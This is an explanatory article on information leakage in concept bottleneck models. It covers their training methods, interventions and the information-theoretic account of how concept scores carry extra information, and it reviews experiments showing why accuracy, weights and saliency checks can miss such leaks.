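# Information leakage in concept bottleneck models: can a model pass inspection for the wrong reasons?

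## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is it meant to guarantee?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes a prediction in two steps. It first scores a fixed list of concepts, which are properties that people have names for, such as "black wings" or "bone spur". It then computes its answer from those scores only. The layer of scores is called the bottleneck because all the information behind the answer has to pass through it. A person who doubts an answer can read the scores, compare them with the photograph or x-ray, and see which ones produced the answer.

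*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form, but the idea is older. In 2009, one group used named attributes to recognise faces and another used them to identify animals. Networks that went straight from pixels to answer soon overtook both on accuracy, and it came to seem that using readable concepts meant making more mistakes. Koh and colleagues described a method that works on almost any modern network. They resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the correct value of its concept.

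### The design, with birds as the example

The standard test case is a bird dataset called CUB. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on these models and found CUB in 72 of them. The dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and paid crowdworkers marked 312 yes-or-no attributes on each one (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

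The crowdworkers were not birders, and one might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows were recorded as having black wings, they labeled every crow that way. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had, which left 112. As a result, the "true" concepts in most CUB experiments describe the species rather than the photograph, so a bird seen from behind can still be labeled as having a striped breast.

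Here x is the photograph, c is the 112 true attribute values and y is the species. The concept encoder g turns the photograph into predicted scores, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f turns the scores into a predicted species, ŷ = f(ĉ), so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, g is a large image network and f is a single linear layer. For each of the 200 species, f computes a weighted sum of the concept scores, and it predicts the species with the highest sum. Anyone can read those weights, but the encoder is as opaque as any other image network.

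The encoder can pass its scores to f in several forms. Its raw output for a concept is a logit, which can be any number, positive for yes and negative for no. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), converts the logit to a probability, so a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of 4 becomes 0.98. A logit model passes on the raw number. A model with soft concepts passes on a continuous score, usually the probability. A model with hard concepts rounds the probability and passes on only yes or no.

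Papers define "hard" and "soft" models differently, which matters when comparing their results. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) distinguishes them by what the label predictor accepts as input at test time. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) also distinguish them by training method, so their soft models are always jointly trained and their hard models never are.

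### Three ways of training it

A CBM is trained to lower two losses, which measure how far its predictions are from the truth. The concept loss L_C compares the predicted concepts with the true ones, and the task loss L_Y compares the predicted species with the true one. Koh and colleagues combined the two losses in three ways.

- Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c), and separately fits f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y). The label predictor learns from true concepts and meets the encoder's output only once the model is in use.
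- Sequential training fits g in the same way and freezes it, then fits f on the predicted concepts by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c), where the concept weight λ sets how much the concepts count against the species.

As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Joint training differs from the other two methods because the species label helps shape the concept scores. In independent and sequential training, the encoder gets no signal about whether its scores led to the right bird.

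On CUB, Koh and colleagues got these error rates:

| Training | What f learns from | Species error | Average concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Predicted concepts, encoder frozen | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | Predicted concepts, encoder still learning | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | n/a |

Joint training seems to offer the best trade-off here, since it recovers most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck and its concepts are, if anything, slightly more accurate. A concept error of 3% is good, but less impressive than it sounds, because a typical CUB attribute is absent from about nine birds in ten, so a model that answered "no" to everything would already have a concept error near 10%.

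*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a mismatch that handicaps independent training: f learns on clean annotations but then has to work with noisy predictions. However, independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meanings. Sequential training removes the mismatch and still keeps the task loss from influencing the encoder.

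### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with the correct value and recomputes the model's answer, without retraining. Suppose the encoder gives a low score to "black wings" for a bird whose wings are black. The user sets the score to yes, f recomputes its 200 totals, and a different species may now have the highest total. Interventions are useful when the concepts are easier to judge than the answer. For example, most people can see the colour of a wing without knowing the species.

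If the scores are probabilities, the user corrects a concept by writing in a 0 or a 1. If they are logits, no finite value means "certainly yes", because the sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for a yes, and to the 5th percentile for a no. They also changed related attributes together, so that one answer about wing colour settled every wing-colour concept. They simulated the users by taking the correct values from the dataset. This assumes that experts never misjudge an attribute, so Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic.

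Their other task was to use ten clinical concepts to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The independently trained model did slightly worse than the others without corrections but better once all ten concepts were corrected, which makes sense because its label predictor learned from true concepts. Correcting the concepts slightly increased the error of one joint model, which Koh and colleagues had trained with a very low concept weight. They concluded that a model's task accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well it will respond to correction.

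*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two uses for interventions besides correcting mistakes. A radiologist who already knows of a bone spur can enter it as a hint, using a concept the model shares. An intervention can also test the model's reasoning. If switching "bone spur" on and off never changes the arthritis grade, the model is not using that concept the way a radiologist would. This test shows how the model uses a concept, not whether the concept causes arthritis. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's reading of swelling can still make its arthritis grade more accurate.

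It is less clear how much real people gain from this. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one, people sorted CUB photographs into two sparrow species, some with help from a six-concept CBM that was right on eight photographs in ten. Unaided participants got 73% right. Those who saw only the model's answer got 79%, those who also saw its concepts got 82%, and those who could change the concepts got 83%. The last two groups did better than unaided participants, but their gain over those who saw only the answer was not statistically significant.

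People intervened sensibly, changing 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy to 86%, which is higher than with the bare answer, though some of the difference may come from keeping the more motivated participants. In the other study, on fraudulent emails, the concepts were vaguer ("time pressure", "operational tone") and intervening brought no measurable gain in accuracy. The evidence that interventions help is therefore decent when the concepts are clear and the task is unfamiliar, but weak otherwise.

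### What the design promises

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is meant to guarantee that its answer depends on the input only through concepts a person understands, so that anyone who checks the concepts has checked the reasoning. By the same standard, Parisini and colleagues call a CBM interpretable if one can trace its output "deterministically and uniquely" to the activation of meaningful concepts.

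The promise contains two claims. The first is that ŷ depends on x only through ĉ. The architecture guarantees this because the label predictor has no other input, so two photographs with identical scores must get identical answers. The second is that the scores ĉ mean what their names suggest. Training aims for this but may not achieve it. Koh and colleagues stated that interventions are valid only to the extent that the predicted concepts match the true ones, and they used concept accuracy to estimate this. But an accurate score can still carry other information, which concept accuracy does not measure.

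The guarantee also covers only half of the model. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), calls this "selective interpretability": people can inspect the reasoning from the concepts onwards, but not how the model gets from pixels to concepts. An experiment by Koh and colleagues shows why this matters. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of scenery for training, then shuffled the scenery for testing. An ordinary network got 63% of the test birds wrong, and the three CBMs got between 48% and 50% wrong. The CBMs did better, but their error was still about double what it was on normal photographs, and their concept error had roughly doubled too. Some information about the scenery had presumably got into the concept scores.

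Verification here means checking that a model's answers follow from its stated concepts, as well as that they are correct. People ask for it most often in medicine. Skirzyński and colleagues use the example of melanoma. Many opaque networks detect it accurately from skin images, but clinicians hesitate to use them because they cannot check how the networks reach their predictions. If a CBM reports "streaks", a clinician can check the image for streaks and check whether the label predictor treats them as raising the probability of melanoma, as it should. Clinicians cannot make either check for a current patient using only a model's average accuracy on past patients. Medicine also suits CBMs because doctors often already define diagnoses in terms of such concepts. For example, radiologists grade arthritis by bone spurs and the narrowing of joints.

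### When the list of concepts leaves something out

All of this works best when the concepts contain everything the input can tell us about the answer. Information theory gives an exact way to say so. The entropy of Y, written H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures in bits how uncertain we are about Y. The conditional entropy H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know C. The mutual information I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) is the number of bits that knowing C tells us about Y. A concept set is incomplete when

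I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) > 0,

that is, when somebody who already knows every true concept could still learn something about the answer by looking at the input.

Suppose there are four equally common species that an expert can always tell apart in a photograph. Then H(Y) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose also that the only concept is "black wings", true of species A and B and false of C and D. Knowing it leaves two equally likely species, so H(Y|C) = 1 bit and I(Y;C) = 1 bit. The photograph determines the species, so H(Y|X,C) = 0 and the concept leaves out I(Y;X|C) = 1 bit. A model that used only wing colour would have to guess between two species and would be right half the time. If a model with this one concept scored 90%, its label predictor would have to be receiving information about the species beyond wing colour. Adding a second concept, "crested head", true of A and C only, reduces I(Y;X|C)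 to zero and makes the set complete.

Knab and colleagues point out that the design implicitly assumes this last situation. The assumption is fairly safe on CUB, because every bird of a species has the same 112 recorded values. As long as no two species share all 112, the true concepts determine the species. The assumption fails quickly when the list of concepts shrinks. When Espinosa Zarlenga cut the list to 22 concepts, an independently trained model named the right species only 48% of the time.

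Real lists tend to resemble the short one, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts read from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread through the body, but the list has no concept for that.

Much of the field's growth since 2020 has gone into getting more concepts with less labour. Of the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Many of the newer models use a language model to propose the concepts and a vision-language model, which matches pictures to text, to score them. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, these models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, so their concept lists are probably incomplete too. Other models change what a concept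 is. Concept embedding models give each concept a whole vector instead of a single number, and *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) drops the fixed list. In that approach, one model describes the image in words, and a separate classifier receives only the description.

The largest version so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a concept layer into the model using a library of over 33,000 concepts and more than a trillion words and word fragments of annotated text. Part of the model's prediction still runs through a component outside the named concepts.

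## How can a concept score carry more than its label says?

A yes-or-no label holds at most one bit of information, but a soft model's score for that label is a decimal number, which can hold much more. With four equally common species again, the single concept "black wings" might be true of A and B and false of C and D. If A's wings are jet black and B's are dark charcoal, the encoder might give A a score of about 0.98 and B about 0.88. Both scores are correct, because both round to yes. But a label predictor that treats any score above 0.95 as species A can separate the two species, even though they share a concept label. If C and D differ in the same way, with scores of 0.02 and 0.12, the score identifies all four species, so it carries 2 bits about the answer, one more than its label does.

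Leakage is information in a concept score that its label does not account for and that the label predictor can use. When the extra information is about the task answer Y, it is called concepts-task leakage, and I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y), where Ĉ is the score and C is the true concept. A score can also contain extra information about a different concept, which is called interconcept leakage. For example, the score for "black wings" might be slightly higher on crested birds than the true link between wings and crests would explain.

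### Scores measure distance

An encoder can score one black wing at 0.98 and another at 0.88 because the score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no, while the label records only which side the image is on. In a typical encoder, the earlier layers turn the image into a list of internal features h, and the last step computes the logit for a concept as a weighted sum, ℓ = w·h + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. The boundary is where ℓ = 0, and it is flat in the space of features. An image's signed distance from it is d = ℓ/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so the score, which is a probability, equals σ(‖w‖·d).

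The distance from an image to one concept's boundary gives the image's position along one direction. When several concepts have boundaries at different angles, the distances to them serve as coordinates, just as the distances to two crossing lines locate a point on a flat sheet. A bottleneck with k scores can therefore pass on up to k coordinates of the image's position, whatever the scores are called.

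Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, described this mechanism and illustrated it with a small example. Their data were points with two features each, 300 points for each of three mutually exclusive concepts. About 60% of the points had a positive answer, and the line between positive and negative cut across the concepts. A network that received the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. A sequentially trained CBM reached 95.9%, even though the CBM's encoder identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time. This was close to the 99.3% of a network that worked directly from the two features.

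When plotted, the encoder's outputs lay in almost the same arrangement as the original data, only slightly stretched. The example favours leakage because three mutually exclusive scores amount to two independent numbers, as many as the input had. A photograph has far more dimensions than a CBM has concepts, so a much smaller share of its information can get through. The form of the score also matters, since passing the outputs through a sigmoid reduced accuracy to 89.5%.

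Their better-known experiment uses concepts that are useless for the task. Mahinpei and colleagues took equal numbers of odd and even digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, excluding 4s and 5s. They built a CBM to tell odd from even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct value of both concepts is "no" for every image, so a predictor that sees only the correct values can do no better than 50%. Training was again sequential, so the encoder was frozen before the label predictor learned to tell odd from even. The label predictor got 69% of the test images right using the encoder's probabilities for the two concepts.

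The encoder never had a positive example of either concept, so its scores are very unlikely to have been good measures of resemblance to a 4 or a 5. They preserved the general layout of the data instead. Both scores carried an imprecise version of the first principal component, which is the direction in which the images vary most. This component had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" score and −0.67 with the "is a 5" score, and on its own it predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage with concepts that they defined by random cuts through the data, so the shared subject matter of digits and parity does not explain the result.

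### What joint training adds

In the digit model, the extra information got into the scores as a by-product. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) had found shortly before, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, that joint training actively pushes it in. They trained models on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten clinical concepts in the bottleneck. Predicting the arthritis grade from that concept's true value gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with the same single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50.

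The tenth concept is the clearest example. Predicting from its true value alone gives an error of 0.80, but a joint model built on that one concept had an error of 0.44. Using all ten concepts only lowered the joint model's error to 0.42, presumably because the one score already contained most of the information the network could get from the x-ray.

Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, and thought that sequential training does not push the encoder to learn about the grade. That is true, but the digit experiment shows that leakage can occur anyway. Their own table already contained a hint of this. The sequential models did better than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other, and they did better than the independent models on all ten, although both kinds use the same encoder. Some of that advantage is not leakage, because a label predictor trained on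 noisy scores also learns how far to rely on them. The gaps are small, at most 0.08 of a grade, whereas joint training cut the error by up to 0.36 compared with the true concept.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use cats and dogs to explain the pressure on a model to put extra information in its concept scores. Suppose the only concepts are "fur" and "tail", which are true of both animals and so cannot separate them. The encoder can still score "fur" slightly above "tail" for a cat and slightly below it for a dog, and the label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

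Some illustrative figures show why training finds this solution. A model without leakage might score both "fur" and "tail" at 0.99 for every animal. If cats and dogs are equally common, the label predictor can't tell them apart, and its task loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the model instead lowers "tail" to 0.97 for cats and "fur" to 0.97 for dogs, the concept loss rises by ln(0.99/0.97), or about 0.02, but the task loss can fall almost to zero because the scores now identify the animal. With the two losses weighted equally, the total can drop by about 0.67. At the λ of 0.01 in the joint bird model, the higher concept loss would add only 0.0002 to the total.

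λ would have to exceed about 34 before this code stopped lowering the total loss. Even then, a fainter code, such as 0.990 against 0.989, would lower it, as long as the label predictor can amplify the difference. In exact arithmetic, no finite weight on the concepts removes the incentive.

Leakage can occur without intent, even when the designers want clean concepts. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the total loss. In joint training, the task loss also affects the encoder's weights, and shifting the concept scores slightly to carry extra information lowers that loss. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also describes the extra information as unintended.

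### Three concepts, one withheld

Mahinpei and colleagues measured the effect of joint training on a task simple enough to work out by hand. They drew three independent numbers, r, s and t, from a bell curve centred on zero. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the answer is yes when at least two of them are. The network receives seven features computed from the numbers, such as r + sin r and the sum of the three squares, but not the numbers themselves. In one version, the bottleneck had two units, for r and s, and the training data included no concept label for t.

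How well could a predictor do if it knew only the true concepts for r and s? Half the time the two agree. Two positives already make the answer yes and two negatives already make it no, so the predictor is always right. The other half of the time they disagree, and the answer depends entirely on t. Since t is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever r and s are, the predictor can only toss a coin. Its best possible accuracy is

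½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

H(Y) = 1 bit and H(Y|C) = ½ bit, so the two concepts leave out half a bit of information about Y. Mahinpei and colleagues put the maximum accuracy at about 83%, reasoning that the two concepts supply two-thirds of the information and a guess supplies half of the rest. This is wrong because t matters only when r and s disagree. Their network, trained on the two true concepts, scored exactly 75%.

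They mostly report AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen yes case above a randomly chosen no case, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Half of the yes cases have two known positives and half have one, while half of the no cases have one and half have none. The predictor therefore ranks every pair correctly except when both cases have exactly one known positive. These ties make up a quarter of pairs, so the ceiling is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875, which is also what the network trained on the true concepts scored.

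The jointly trained CBM, with the same two concepts in its bottleneck, scored 0.999. Its accuracy was over 90% at every concept weight up to 0.1. Information about t must have passed through the two named scores, since they were the only route. Each score predicted whether t was positive with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a clean score. They still predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. Leaking t therefore made the model's answer almost perfect while reducing concept accuracy very little, as the cat-and-dog arithmetic would suggest.

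### Spare units and decorrelated features

Because the model needs t, Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled unit, hoping that it would capture t and keep it out of the other two. Across repeated runs, the new unit predicted t with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4. This figure somewhat understates how well the idea worked, because an unlabelled unit has no fixed direction. It could encode t perfectly with yes and no swapped, and its AUC would then be 0. But the AUC varied so much between runs that nobody could rely on the unit to represent t consistently.

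The named units leaked somewhat less information about t. Their AUC for t fell from about 0.75 to between 0.68 and 0.69, not far above the 0.64 to 0.66 in a model that had labels for all three concepts. But they still leaked some, and in some runs the spare unit also picked up information about r and s. The total loss depends on whether t reaches the label predictor, regardless of which unit carries it, so the model could use the spare unit for t without removing t from the named units.

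Another repair is to stop the scores from overlapping. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, designed a layer that does this in two steps. It first whitens the network's features, shifting and mixing them until every dimension has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and no two dimensions correlate. Rotation keeps the data whitened, so the layer can then choose the rotation that gives examples of each concept the highest values on that concept's own axis.

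Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network with this layer to decide whether a digit between 1 and 6 is less than 4. They aligned two of the layer's eight dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2", and aligned none with "is a 3". Most runs aligned only one of the two concepts well. They chose a run that aligned both and passed the purity checks Chen and colleagues had proposed. They then trained a small second network to recognise the three digits from just one dimension. It could recognise any of the three from any dimension with over 95% accuracy.

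One reason is that two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. Let a be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let b = a². Their correlation is zero because b is 1 whether a is −1 or 1, but a still determines b. Whitening removes linear relationships but can leave nonlinear ones like this.

The other reason is specific to image networks. Each "dimension" of this layer is a grid of values covering the picture. The purity checks reduce the grid to one number, but the second network received the whole grid. The final layer of the original network received only one averaged value per dimension, so the test proves that the information was present but not that this classifier used all of it. A network with more layers after the whitening step could have used all of it. The classifier's weights were also misleading. "Is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for the task, but their weights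 were 0.874 and 0.056.

### All of the concept, but not only the concept

These failures have a common explanation, which Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, put in terms of information theory. Because a score depends only on the input, everything it contains about the input splits into two parts:

I(Ĉ;X) = I(Ĉ;C) + I(Ĉ;X|C).

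A concept score can contain information about its own concept and other information about the input. The concept loss increases the first kind, since a score that predicts its label well must contain the concept. Nothing in the standard training methods reduces the second kind. In statistical terms, training makes each score sufficient for its concept (it contains everything there is to know about the concept) but does not make it minimal (containing nothing else).

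Almudévar and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a score could encode the whole input and still meet its training objective. For example, its first decimal place could be 9 for yes and 0 for no, while the later decimal places encode the photograph. The concept loss would still be low. Real networks do not go nearly that far, but the argument explains why the digit scores contained so much information they weren't trained to contain. Almudévar and colleagues propose a minimal CBM, which adds a penalty on any information in a score beyond its concept.

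They also checked whether standard CBMs keep information that is irrelevant to both the concepts and the task. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, the task was to name the shape, and the concepts left out the scene's orientation, which is unrelated to shape. A standard CBM's concept representations still reduced uncertainty about orientation by 20.6%, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary network. In MPI3D, which shows objects on a robot arm, the figures for an irrelevant vertical position were 7.4% and 11.3%. So concept training discards some irrelevant information but keeps a good deal of it. On CUB, it discarded no measurable amount, as both kinds of network gave a 3.8% reduction in uncertainty about bird attributes missing from the concept list.

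The surplus information in a score depends partly on how much of the picture the encoder can use. Margeloiu and colleagues had seen signs of this in saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a score. Their maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, though they warned that saliency methods may be unreliable for this purpose. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They trained encoders on the bird concepts alone, froze them, and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time with an encoder that used the whole photograph, but 43% of the time with one that computed each score from a patch 33 pixels square. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 95.8% to 90.4%.

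Most of the species information had therefore come from beyond any local patch, although Saralajew and colleagues note that swapping encoders may change more than the field of view. Training on the bird labels encourages this, because they describe the species rather than the photograph, so an encoder can predict all 112 very well by recognising the species. The labels match what annotators recorded for the individual photograph only about 82% of the time, so an encoder that scores well above that must be using clues to the species. Even the patch-based encoder based its scores for body, wing and tail concepts mainly on the head.

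The formal definition of leakage excludes much of this. If the recorded concepts already determine the species, scores that reveal the species add no information about it beyond the labels. But the scores still don't match what a person can see in the photograph.

### Conditions that increase leakage

Any soft CBM can leak information, but the amount varies a lot. Parisini and colleagues isolated four causes by training many models and changing one condition at a time.

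Weak concept supervision is the most obvious cause. When λ is low, distorting a concept score adds little to the training loss, as in the cat-and-dog example. Raising λ reduces leakage, but never eliminated it in their experiments. This fits the digit result, where sequential training also leaked, because joint training with a very high λ amounts to sequential training. The task loss can greatly reduce concept accuracy. When Saralajew and colleagues added joint training to their patch-based encoder on the bird data, concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, while the species accuracy available from its scores rose from 43% to 55%.

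Over-expressive scores are another cause. Parisini and colleagues found that logits leak more than probabilities, and that the vectors in concept embedding models leak substantially whatever the settings. The sigmoid that turns logits into probabilities is reversible, so in principle it destroys no information, but it makes some information harder to use. Logits of 8 and 10 are easy to tell apart, but their probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.99995, and a label predictor would need very large weights to separate them.

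Missing concepts also increase leakage. In the three-concept task, the named scores contained more information about t when t had no label than when it had one. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete concept lists normal in practice, so this cause will usually be present.

Leakage can occur even when the concept list is complete, because the label predictor can have the wrong form for the task. Suppose the predictor is linear, as in the bird model, and the correct answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the true values, with a single cut-off, can express that rule. With soft concepts, the encoder can make up for this by adjusting the scores. It can score both concepts 0.55 when both are true and 0.05 when neither is. When only one is true, it can score that one 0.95 and the other 0.45. The sums are then 1.10, 0.10 and 1.40, so a cut-off at 1.25 gives the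 right answer every time.

All of those scores round to the correct value, and no concept is missing, but the score for a true concept is 0.55 or 0.95 depending on the other concept. This is interconcept leakage. Havasi and colleagues describe a related problem with the encoder. A standard encoder scores each concept separately, so it cannot express that fur and scales never occur together. A label predictor that receives soft scores can learn that pattern from them, but one that receives hard values such as "fur: yes, scales: yes" lacks the information to resolve the contradiction.

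## Can a leaky model pass the checks a reviewer would normally run?

To check whether a CBM bases its predictions on its concepts, a reviewer would normally measure concept accuracy, read the label predictor's weights, look at saliency maps and try interventions. A leaky model can pass all of these checks. Interventions are the most informative, but even they can miss a leak, especially in models that represent each concept with a vector.

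### Concept accuracy

Low concept accuracy shows that an encoder has failed to learn its concepts. It is also a rough sign of leakage. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) trained a CBM on news articles with pictures. The concepts it predicted badly leaked more about the article's category than the ones it predicted well.

Concept accuracy depends only on whether a score falls on the correct side of 0.5, so it doesn't measure information leaked through the exact value. Parisini and colleagues show this with a task whose answer is yes when at least one of two concepts is true. A soft model with a concept weight λ of 1 had practically the same concept accuracy as a hard model, yet its scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the answer. When λ was 0.01, the scores for the first concept were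 distributed more like the answer than like the concept.

AUC is a finer measure because it depends on how the scores rank the images. It separated the hard model from the soft one here, but Parisini and colleagues found it was not sensitive enough on more complex tasks. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn their concepts from a vision-language model instead of human annotators. Accurate concepts in these models were also often poor in other respects, such as leakage.

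### Three matched pairs

The clearest evidence comes from three pairs of models that Parisini and colleagues chose because the ordinary scores did not distinguish the two models in each pair. The first pair was trained on the three-number task from the previous section, and the second on dSprites, a set of drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts. The third was trained on 3dshapes, which shows a single object in a computer-drawn room and has six concepts, such as whether the object is small.

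| Task | Concept scores and λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Three numbers | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.000 |
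| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.674 |

The intervention score is

S_int = (accuracy of a reference predictor) − (accuracy of the model after correcting every concept).

The reference predictor has the same form as the model's own label predictor, but it learns from the true concepts. A score of zero means the corrected model does as well as the true concepts allow.

The reference predictor gets 100% on all three tasks, so the scores are easy to convert back to accuracies. The second 3dshapes model fell from 100% to about 33% when Parisini and colleagues replaced its concept scores with the true values. Those scores were already right to within rounding, so the corrections hardly ever changed a yes to a no or the reverse. They only removed the extra information in the decimals, which the label predictor had been relying on. On dSprites, both models started at 96.5%,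 and correcting all the concepts raised one to 100% and lowered the other to about 86%.

The pairs also match on F1, which combines missed and false detections, and on AUC. The task AUC figures for 3dshapes are about 0.2, which is worse than guessing, even though the models get every answer right. This is probably an artefact of the calculation, and the comparison doesn't depend on these figures. The pairs show that a model with good scores can have a large leak, but not how often this happens, because Parisini and colleagues selected them.

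The earlier example with a single concept, "black wings", shows how a correction can lower accuracy. The label predictor identified all four species from small differences in the concept's score. If a user replaces the scores with the true values, A and B both get a 1, and the model classifies both as A. C and D both get a 0, and the model classifies both as C. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though no concept was wrong.

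A reviewer could also detect leakage in this bird model by comparing its task accuracy with the best possible accuracy from true concepts, which is 50%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above that maximum. This check works when the concept list is incomplete, but in the matched pairs the maximum is 100%, so no model can exceed it.

### Reading the weights

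If the label predictor is a single linear layer, its weights show how much each concept score counts towards each answer. A reviewer who reads the weights can catch some faults, such as a melanoma model that treats streaks as a sign of health, and can also catch a crude leak.

In the cat-and-dog code, the two scores are 0.99 and 0.97. To give its answer a probability of 99%, the label predictor has to amplify that difference of 0.02, which takes weights of about +230 on "fur" and −230 on "tail". Weights that large would make any reader suspicious. But if the encoder passes on logits instead, the same scores become 4.6 and 3.5, and weights of about +4 and −4 are enough. A negative weight on "tail" is still odd for a cat, but a reader could easily miss it in a list of 112 concepts.

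A weight shows how much a score counts, but not what information the score contains. A clean "black wings" score and a leaky one can have the same weight. Margeloiu and colleagues compared how much each concept mattered in their bird models with how much it mattered to a predictor that received the true concepts. The two patterns agreed only partly, with an R² (the share of variation in one that the other accounts for) of 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. A reviewer who had only the joint model's weights could not make this comparison.

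Long concept lists cause another difficulty. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) trained a CBM to sort photographs into 200 activities. A language model proposed the concepts, and CLIP, a vision-language model, scored them. For one photograph of frying, sensible concepts like "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven" contributed most, but 332 concepts contributed in total. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the model changed its answer to "cooking". The other 307 contributions were individually tiny, but together they were about as large as the top eight.

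An explanation listing the top concepts would therefore have looked convincing but left out what decided the answer. Tong and colleagues think the long tail is a hidden pattern encoded in the scores. That is plausible, but many weak, legitimate clues can also add up to a decision, so the example is better evidence against short explanations than for leakage.

### Saliency maps

Saliency maps check the encoder by estimating which pixels influenced a concept score. Margeloiu and colleagues tried three saliency methods on the concept "leg colour", and none of them highlighted the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different method and also found that the maps rarely matched what a person would look at. The maps often highlighted the bird's eye for concepts unrelated to eyes, though some picked out the right region,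 such as one for "dagger-shaped bill".

These maps can reveal that an encoder uses the wrong part of the image, but they are a poor test of leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues got equally bad maps from an independently trained model, whose label predictor never learned to use leaked information. This may be partly because the bird labels describe the species, so an encoder can get "leg colour" right without using the leg. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns that without tests on datasets that label each image separately, people may wrongly conclude that CBMs can't learn the right features.

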